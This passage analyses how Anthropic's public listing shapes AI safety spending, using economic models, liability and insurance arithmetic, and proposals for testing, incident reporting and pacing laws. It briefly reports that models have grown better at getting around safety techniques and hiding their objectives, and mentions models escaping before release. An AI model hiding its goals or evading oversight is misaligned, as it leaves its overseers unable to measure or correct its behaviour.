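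Analysts may also make workplaces safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage. Those companies invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. The two results are compatible because analysts both set the forecasts that managers strain to meet and ask awkward questions when people get hurt.

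Comparing listed companies with private ones comes closer to showing what a listing might change. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, matched American environmental records from 2007 to 2016 with the accounts of 2,345 companies. They chose greenhouse gases because the polluter bears almost none of the harm. With industry, location, size and debt controlled for, independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than listed ones. The private companies were also less likely to be penalized for breaking environmental rules, though that result was weaker when each was compared with a similar listed company.

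Private companies backed by investment firms did not differ clearly from listed companies. Labs such as OpenAI also depend on outside investors who want a return, as Anthropic did before it listed. If these labs resemble the investor-backed companies, going public may change their behavior less than critics fear. However, investor-backed companies made up only about 2% of the sample, so the data could have missed a moderate difference.

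The independent companies may also be a poor guide for other reasons. Many private energy companies are cooperatives owned by their customers, who breathe the local air and pay the bills. And companies that care about pollution may prefer to stay private. Shive and Forster tried to correct for that choice statistically, and their results held up.

The listed companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises emitted more. This fits Stein's model, in which a higher w leads to deeper cuts. But companies with more mutual-fund owners and larger boards emitted less, so the effect of shareholders depends on who they are.

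Kini and colleagues found a similar pattern in product recalls. Recalls were less common at companies with more long-term institutional shareholders, who tend to monitor managers closely. They were more common at companies with a lot of debt, which fits the idea that managers short of money spend less on quality. Companies that spent more on research had fewer recalls, as did those that used their labor and equipment more productively. Companies with a large market share had more recalls, as did those in unionized industries.

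They also tested whether the chief executive's pay affected recalls. Neither the chief executive's exposure to the share price nor the reward for making it more volatile generally had an effect. That reward comes from stock options, which might encourage carelessness because an option to buy shares at today's price pays off if the price rises but loses no more after a large fall than after a small one. Suppose a risky release has an even chance of raising an $88 share to $118 or lowering it to $48. Shareholders lose $5 on average, while the holder of an option to buy at $88 gains $15. A large pay gap between the chief executive and the next layer of executives did predict more recalls, perhaps because ambitious executives took more risks to win the top job.

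Recalls are a flawed measure of safety, though, because a company that looks hard for defects will recall more products than one that avoids finding them. Some of these traits may therefore predict honesty rather than carelessness.

### How a listing can help a careful lab

To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its dangers in a document for which it is legally liable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists several of the company's admissions about safety. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

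Disclosure of this kind could weaken the trap in Stein's model, which depends on investors not seeing what managers cut. If a lab published its safety spending separately each quarter, investors could add it back to profit, and a lab that spent more would not look less successful. But the figure alone wouldn't show whether the work was useful. The prospectus also has a narrower purpose, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it covers little of the risk to everyone else.

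The money from the offering is another advantage. A two-month delay doesn't directly use up any cash. Even if it wiped out two months of revenue, the company would lose about $11 billion, less than 5% of its cash after the offering. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that a listing also makes a lab less dependent on a few technology companies such as Google and Amazon. A single large backer can threaten to withhold the next round of funding more easily than many scattered shareholders can.

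Private labs have to satisfy investors too. OpenAI had no listed shares in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within days. The directors most concerned with safety soon left, and several researchers with similar concerns left later. Jesse Fried, who studies corporate law, told Fortune (2026) that the board had put investors at risk and achieved "the exact opposite of their mission". The dispute shows that a board can have the legal power to act and still lose if the people it depends on refuse to follow. But because it had several causes, it doesn't show what investors alone would have done.

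### Tallarita's warning and Amodei's promise

Roberto Tallarita sees a similar weakness at Anthropic. Dissolving the trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders entitled to vote. He told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He thinks their large financial stakes could influence their approach.

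Dario Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", Huamani reported. But on the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and he argued that its stronger finances only increased its resolve. He compared the company's approach to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that can do 200, while working out how to go faster safely.

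Tallarita is right that the founders and employees have a motive and a possible way to abolish the body the founders created to protect the company's mission. But a single founder can block this, and publicly abolishing a body they created themselves would be an unusual step for the founders. Shortening a test by two weeks would be much easier, because it needs no vote and outsiders might never notice. Stein's model predicts pressure to make this kind of cut.

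Amodei's promise also has limits. According to Mowshowitz, the registration statement indicates that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in whether or not other labs do, but that most of its plan for slower development depends on the rest of the industry joining. That condition comes from competition and would apply even if Anthropic had no share price. Some investors may also have allowed for the company's mission already. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that its public benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock. Investors who paid less because they expected delays have less reason to sell when one comes.

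Outsiders could check the promise by recording how long Anthropic tests each model before release. If tests got shorter just before quarterly results or dates when employees can sell shares, then returned to normal, that would be better evidence of pressure from the share price than any movement in the price.

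## Finding the harms a share price leaves out, and the rules that could put them back

Even if investors could see every safety test and no employee planned to sell shares, a lab might still spend too little on safety, because its share price, though accurate, would reflect only what shareholders stand to lose.

### Harm that never reaches shareholders

Strangers often bear the harm, and in the first carmaker example, the courts made the company pay for only a fifth of it. Victims of an AI system may be compensated for an even smaller share. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients seeking compensation would have to find out which model the hackers used and prove that its developer was at fault.

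Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, because limited liability means they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Amodei has warned that rogue AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is still less than the $1.5 trillion Anthropic was worth at its offer price. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $15 trillion of harm, shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion and bear none of the other $13.5 trillion. Victims would collect even less than $1.5 trillion, because most of Anthropic's value is expected profit that would disappear with the company. Its cash after the offering, about $248 billion, would cover less than two cents of each dollar of harm.

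If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no victims to sue and no company to pay them. Share prices reflect some of this danger, since investors would receive no more profits, but an event study would probably miss it. Suppose news raises the chance of human extinction this year by one percentage point. Every share should fall by about 1%, including shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI, so if Anthropic's β is 1, its abnormal return is zero. Its shareholders lose $15 billion, and the expected number of deaths rises by 80 million.

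### How the limit on losses reduces safety spending

Economists call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility treats an accident as if it would cost only $100 million.

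Let H be the harm from an accident, V the company's value, s its yearly safety spending and p(s) the yearly chance of an accident, which falls as s rises. If the company must pay for any accident it causes, it chooses s to minimize

s + p(s) × min(H, V)

whereas the best choice for society minimizes

s + p(s) × H

Suppose H is $15 trillion and the chance of an accident is

p(s) = 2% × e^(−s/5)

with s in billions of dollars. These numbers are invented, but they have a realistic feature, which is that each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. The first $5 billion cuts the chance from 2% to 0.74%, and the next $5 billion cuts it to 0.27%. Spending should stop when another dollar would save only a dollar of expected losses, which happens at

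s = 5 × ln(0.004 × M)

where M is the loss that the decision-maker counts, in billions of dollars.

| Who decides | Loss counted | Safety spending a year | Chance of accident | Expected harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab worth $50 billion | $50 billion | None | 2% | $300 billion |
| Lab worth $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $9.0 billion | 0.33% | $50 billion |
| Society | $15 trillion | $20.5 billion | 0.033% | $5 billion |

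If the larger lab spent another $11.5 billion a year, it would prevent $45 billion of expected harm. But its shareholders' expected loss would fall by only $4.5 billion, so they would rather not pay. If the pandemic did $30 trillion of harm instead, the best level of spending for society would rise to $23.9 billion, but the lab would still spend $9.0 billion.

The smaller lab spends nothing because the first dollar it spent on safety would save it only 20 cents. Shavell likewise found that companies with few enough assets take no care. A real lab of that size would still spend something to keep its customers and to avoid smaller accidents it would have to pay for in full. In this respect a high share price makes a lab more careful, because its owners have more to lose.

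The limit also affects whether a lab builds a dangerous model. Suppose a model would earn $40 billion but has a 1% chance of causing the pandemic. Shareholders' expected loss from the risk is $15 billion, so they want to go ahead, even though the expected harm to everyone is $150 billion.

### Owners of the whole market

Many investors hold index funds, which own shares in almost every large listed company. A pandemic caused by a lab would also hurt airlines, banks and shops, so these investors have a reason to want safer labs even if the lab responsible could never pay for the damage.

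Suppose a third of the $15 trillion falls on other companies that the same investors own. The investors lose $5 trillion there and $1.5 trillion on the lab, but their other companies receive a third of the lab's payments, $0.5 trillion, in compensation, so their net loss is $6 trillion. If they ran the lab, they would spend $15.9 billion a year on safety and reduce the expected harm to $12.5 billion, which would close most of the gap between the lab and society.

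Shive and Forster found that listed companies with more mutual-fund owners emitted less greenhouse gas, which fits this argument, although such funds may also prefer cleaner companies. But Anthropic's founders run the company, and unlike diversified investors, they have large fortunes tied up in it. Index funds also own chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from rapid AI development, so their interest in safety competes with an interest in speed. Even a perfectly diversified shareholder doesn't count deaths or the losses of people who own no shares.

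Neither kind of owner would choose enough safety, so other remedies have to make up the shortfall. They differ in which of the harms omitted from the share price they can address.

| Remedy | Harm to strangers | Harm above the company's value | Nobody left to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | If victims can prove their case | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | If victims can prove their case | Up to the insured amount | No |
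| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | If tests find the danger |
| Reporting deadlines | Indirectly | Indirectly | Only through near misses |
| Public benefit corporation | If directors choose | If directors choose | If directors choose |
| Limits on all labs | Yes | Yes | If labs comply |

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can use liability to make a company pay strangers, but the company can't pay more than it has. Shavell found that this limit weakens a negligence rule less than strict liability, because a company that takes the required care pays nothing. In the example, the $1.5 trillion lab's total yearly cost under strict liability is $14.0 billion: $9.0 billion for safety and $5.0 billion in expected losses. If courts require $20.5 billion of safety spending, the lab is better off ignoring the requirement. If they require $13.5 billion, it complies, and the expected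 harm drops from $50 billion to about $20 billion. A modest standard can therefore prevent more harm than an ideal one. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that the comparison between the two rules can change when companies pay for care in money, as labs do.

Labs have little reason to insure themselves against the largest accidents. Full coverage of the $15 trillion would cost the larger lab $50 billion a year at its current level of safety, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm its shareholders would not otherwise bear. Governments could make insurance compulsory. If insurers could see how careful the lab was and set the premium to match, the lab would do best by spending $20.5 billion on safety and $5 billion on the premium, which is also the best choice for society. If insurers couldn't see how careful it was, a fully insured lab would gain nothing from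 safety spending, and a fair premium would be $300 billion.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction and warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets. A lab worth $50 billion that had to insure against $1 trillion of harm would pay about $12 billion a year for insurance and safety, nearly a quarter of its value, and would probably close. Its closure would be a loss if its models would have done more good than harm, but in this example its expected harm was $300 billion a year.

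Both of Shavell's papers are theoretical, so we can't use them to estimate how much safer insured labs would be. Insurers would also struggle to judge safety work that even a lab's own shareholders can't see. No insurer could pay $15 trillion, and a more realistic policy of $100 billion would raise the amount at stake for Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion, which in the example adds only $0.3 billion to its safety spending.

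### Testing before release

Liability works only after an accident, when the company may have no money left. A regulator that tests a model beforehand can prevent an accident that no company could pay for. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models, the most capable ones, to cars, airplanes and drugs, and called for governments to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

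A two-month delay for tests would cost a lab about 1.3% of its value if it pushed back all future profits. Shareholders should accept that only if the tests lower the chance of a ruinous accident by more than 1.3 percentage points. If the harm is ten times the lab's value, a reduction of 0.13 points is enough to justify that cost for society, although customers also lose something by waiting. When the reduction falls between those two figures, requiring the tests prevents harm that a profit-seeking lab would choose to risk.

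Experience with drugs only partly supports testing. Vioxx passed the FDA's review and still caused heart attacks, though the agency's refusals may have stopped other dangerous drugs. For AI, the main doubt is whether the tester can keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so testing would accomplish little unless CAISI had enough staff and tools for every new model. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

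California and New York already require these labs to publish safety frameworks and summaries of test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. Evaluators have a reason to go easy on a lab that chooses and pays them, which is an argument for having the government select them.

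### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A reporting duty gives courts, insurers and regulators the information they need to make a lab pay for harm. It also reveals near misses, which matter most for disasters that nobody would survive to investigate. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission interprets this to include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines don't bind labs or courts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. The accompanying code of practice isn't binding either, so a lab could still dispute that a particular breach counts.

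The penalty may also be too small. Suppose reporting an incident would lower a lab's value by 2%, or $30 billion, and the fine for hiding it is $2 billion, about the EU's maximum for Anthropic at its current revenue. If q is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, concealing it costs shareholders q × $32 billion on average, so they are better off concealing it unless q is above 94%. For reporting to pay when q is 50%, the fine would have to be $30 billion. Lawsuits and lost trust would add to the cost of a cover-up that came out, but with a $2 billion fine they would have to add $28 billion.

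Higher penalties could also discourage labs from looking for incidents, because the carmakers most tempted to delay recalls investigate least. *Before It's Too Late* suggests that regulators supervise how much effort companies put into investigations, as well as penalizing late recalls. A regulator could require labs to keep records of what their agents do, and check how staff follow up on alarms. This would produce many minor reports, and a regulator with too few people to read them could miss the serious ones.

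### Anthropic's trust and the directors it appoints

A company can also change whom its directors serve. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors already have to weigh other people's interests alongside profit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

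Directors could prevent a lot of harm by giving even a little weight to people outside the company. Suppose the directors of the $1.5 trillion lab count 10% of the harm above the company's value. They spend $12.2 billion on safety instead of $9.0 billion, and the expected harm falls from $50 billion to $26 billion. Shareholders lose only $0.8 billion a year, because most of the extra spending is offset by a lower chance of losing the company. Public benefit status allows directors to make this choice but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people harmed, can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with those of others.

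Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust holds this power through Class T shares, which pay nothing and carry no vote on most other matters. The founders effectively control the election of the other three directors.

The trust's power grew in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trustees would elect a growing number of directors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* tied the increases to dates and fundraising milestones. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the early design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers had defended this as a failsafe for stockholders in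 case the trustees acted badly.

NPR reported that, since the listing, a shareholder majority can dissolve the trust only if all seven founders agree. This rule protects the trust from outside investors but not from the founders and employees acting together. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, so its independence may matter more in ten years than it does now.

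There is little evidence on how such a trust behaves when safety and profit conflict. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him from returning. On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building its next model, from November to January. The trust is meant to make such delays possible, but founders who already wanted to slow down would have done the same without one. A better test would be a delay that the trust's directors wanted and the founders opposed.

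### Amodei's proposals for all labs

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks, it would cost shareholders about $15 billion. A law that slowed every lab would at least keep customers from leaving for a faster rival.

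Dario Amodei (2026) outlines such a law in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He bases it on five principles and says that Anthropic has begun to follow them voluntarily. The table combines his list with details from Parekh.

| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Labs assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally |
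| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, as bank examiners do |
| Speed limit | Labs wait before using a new model to help build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass set levels of capability without matching safeguards |

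Rules on training and internal use would close a gap left by pre-release tests, since a model can escape or be stolen before release. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that labs use for research, but he now prefers thresholds based on capability because they reward labs for making models safer. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect labs from lawsuits. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first.

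The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors as well as the race between labs. But the race alone could explain the gap, since a private lab would also fall behind if it waited three months while its rivals did not.

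Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks labs should stop. If dangerous self-improvement is six model generations away, as he supposes it might be, the waits would add 12 weeks in total, compared with 12 to 18 months under the longer limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role rather than his numbers. He questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

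Amodei's answer is that a leading lab can push the others to adopt its safety practices. He says that when recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always became more interested in it. His evidence is his own experience. This "Race to the Top" works through the market for talent, not the share price, and probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy. Neither it nor an unenforced voluntary agreement, like the one the labs signed at the White House in September, gives a rival much reason to accept a delay that costs billions of dollars.

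### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards.

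Fixed costs favor large companies, but a start-up would pay nothing if the law covered only frontier models. The first step in judging Sacks's charge is therefore to check which models a bill covers.

Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day the essay appeared, but this is weak support for his view. The law was still only a proposal. If it would raise Anthropic's value by 10% by holding back competitors, and the essay made it three percentage points more likely to pass, the shares should have risen by 0.3%. With the same change in odds, the law would have to nearly quadruple the company's value to explain the full 8%. Large moves were also common. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before and recovered to about $91.50 before that morning's rise. The essay also announced a voluntary delay, which should have affected the price differently from the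 proposed law.

A proper test would examine the share prices of several companies on days when a law's chances of passing changed sharply. If the law helps large labs by raising their rivals' costs, good news for the law should lift the large labs' shares and lower those of the smaller developers it covers. Shares in companies that buy AI services should also fall, because those companies would pay more. If the smaller developers' shares rose too, investors would more likely be expecting savings from a slower race. For smaller developers with no listed shares, researchers could compare the venture capital funding of those the law covers with that of those it doesn't.

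The best opportunity to test for capture may come in 2027. Parekh notes that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the new Congress, but it would need President Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill that investors expected to become law, a fall in Anthropic's shares and a rise in those of smaller developers would be consistent with capture. A rise in both would suggest that investors had expected the law to cost Anthropic money too.
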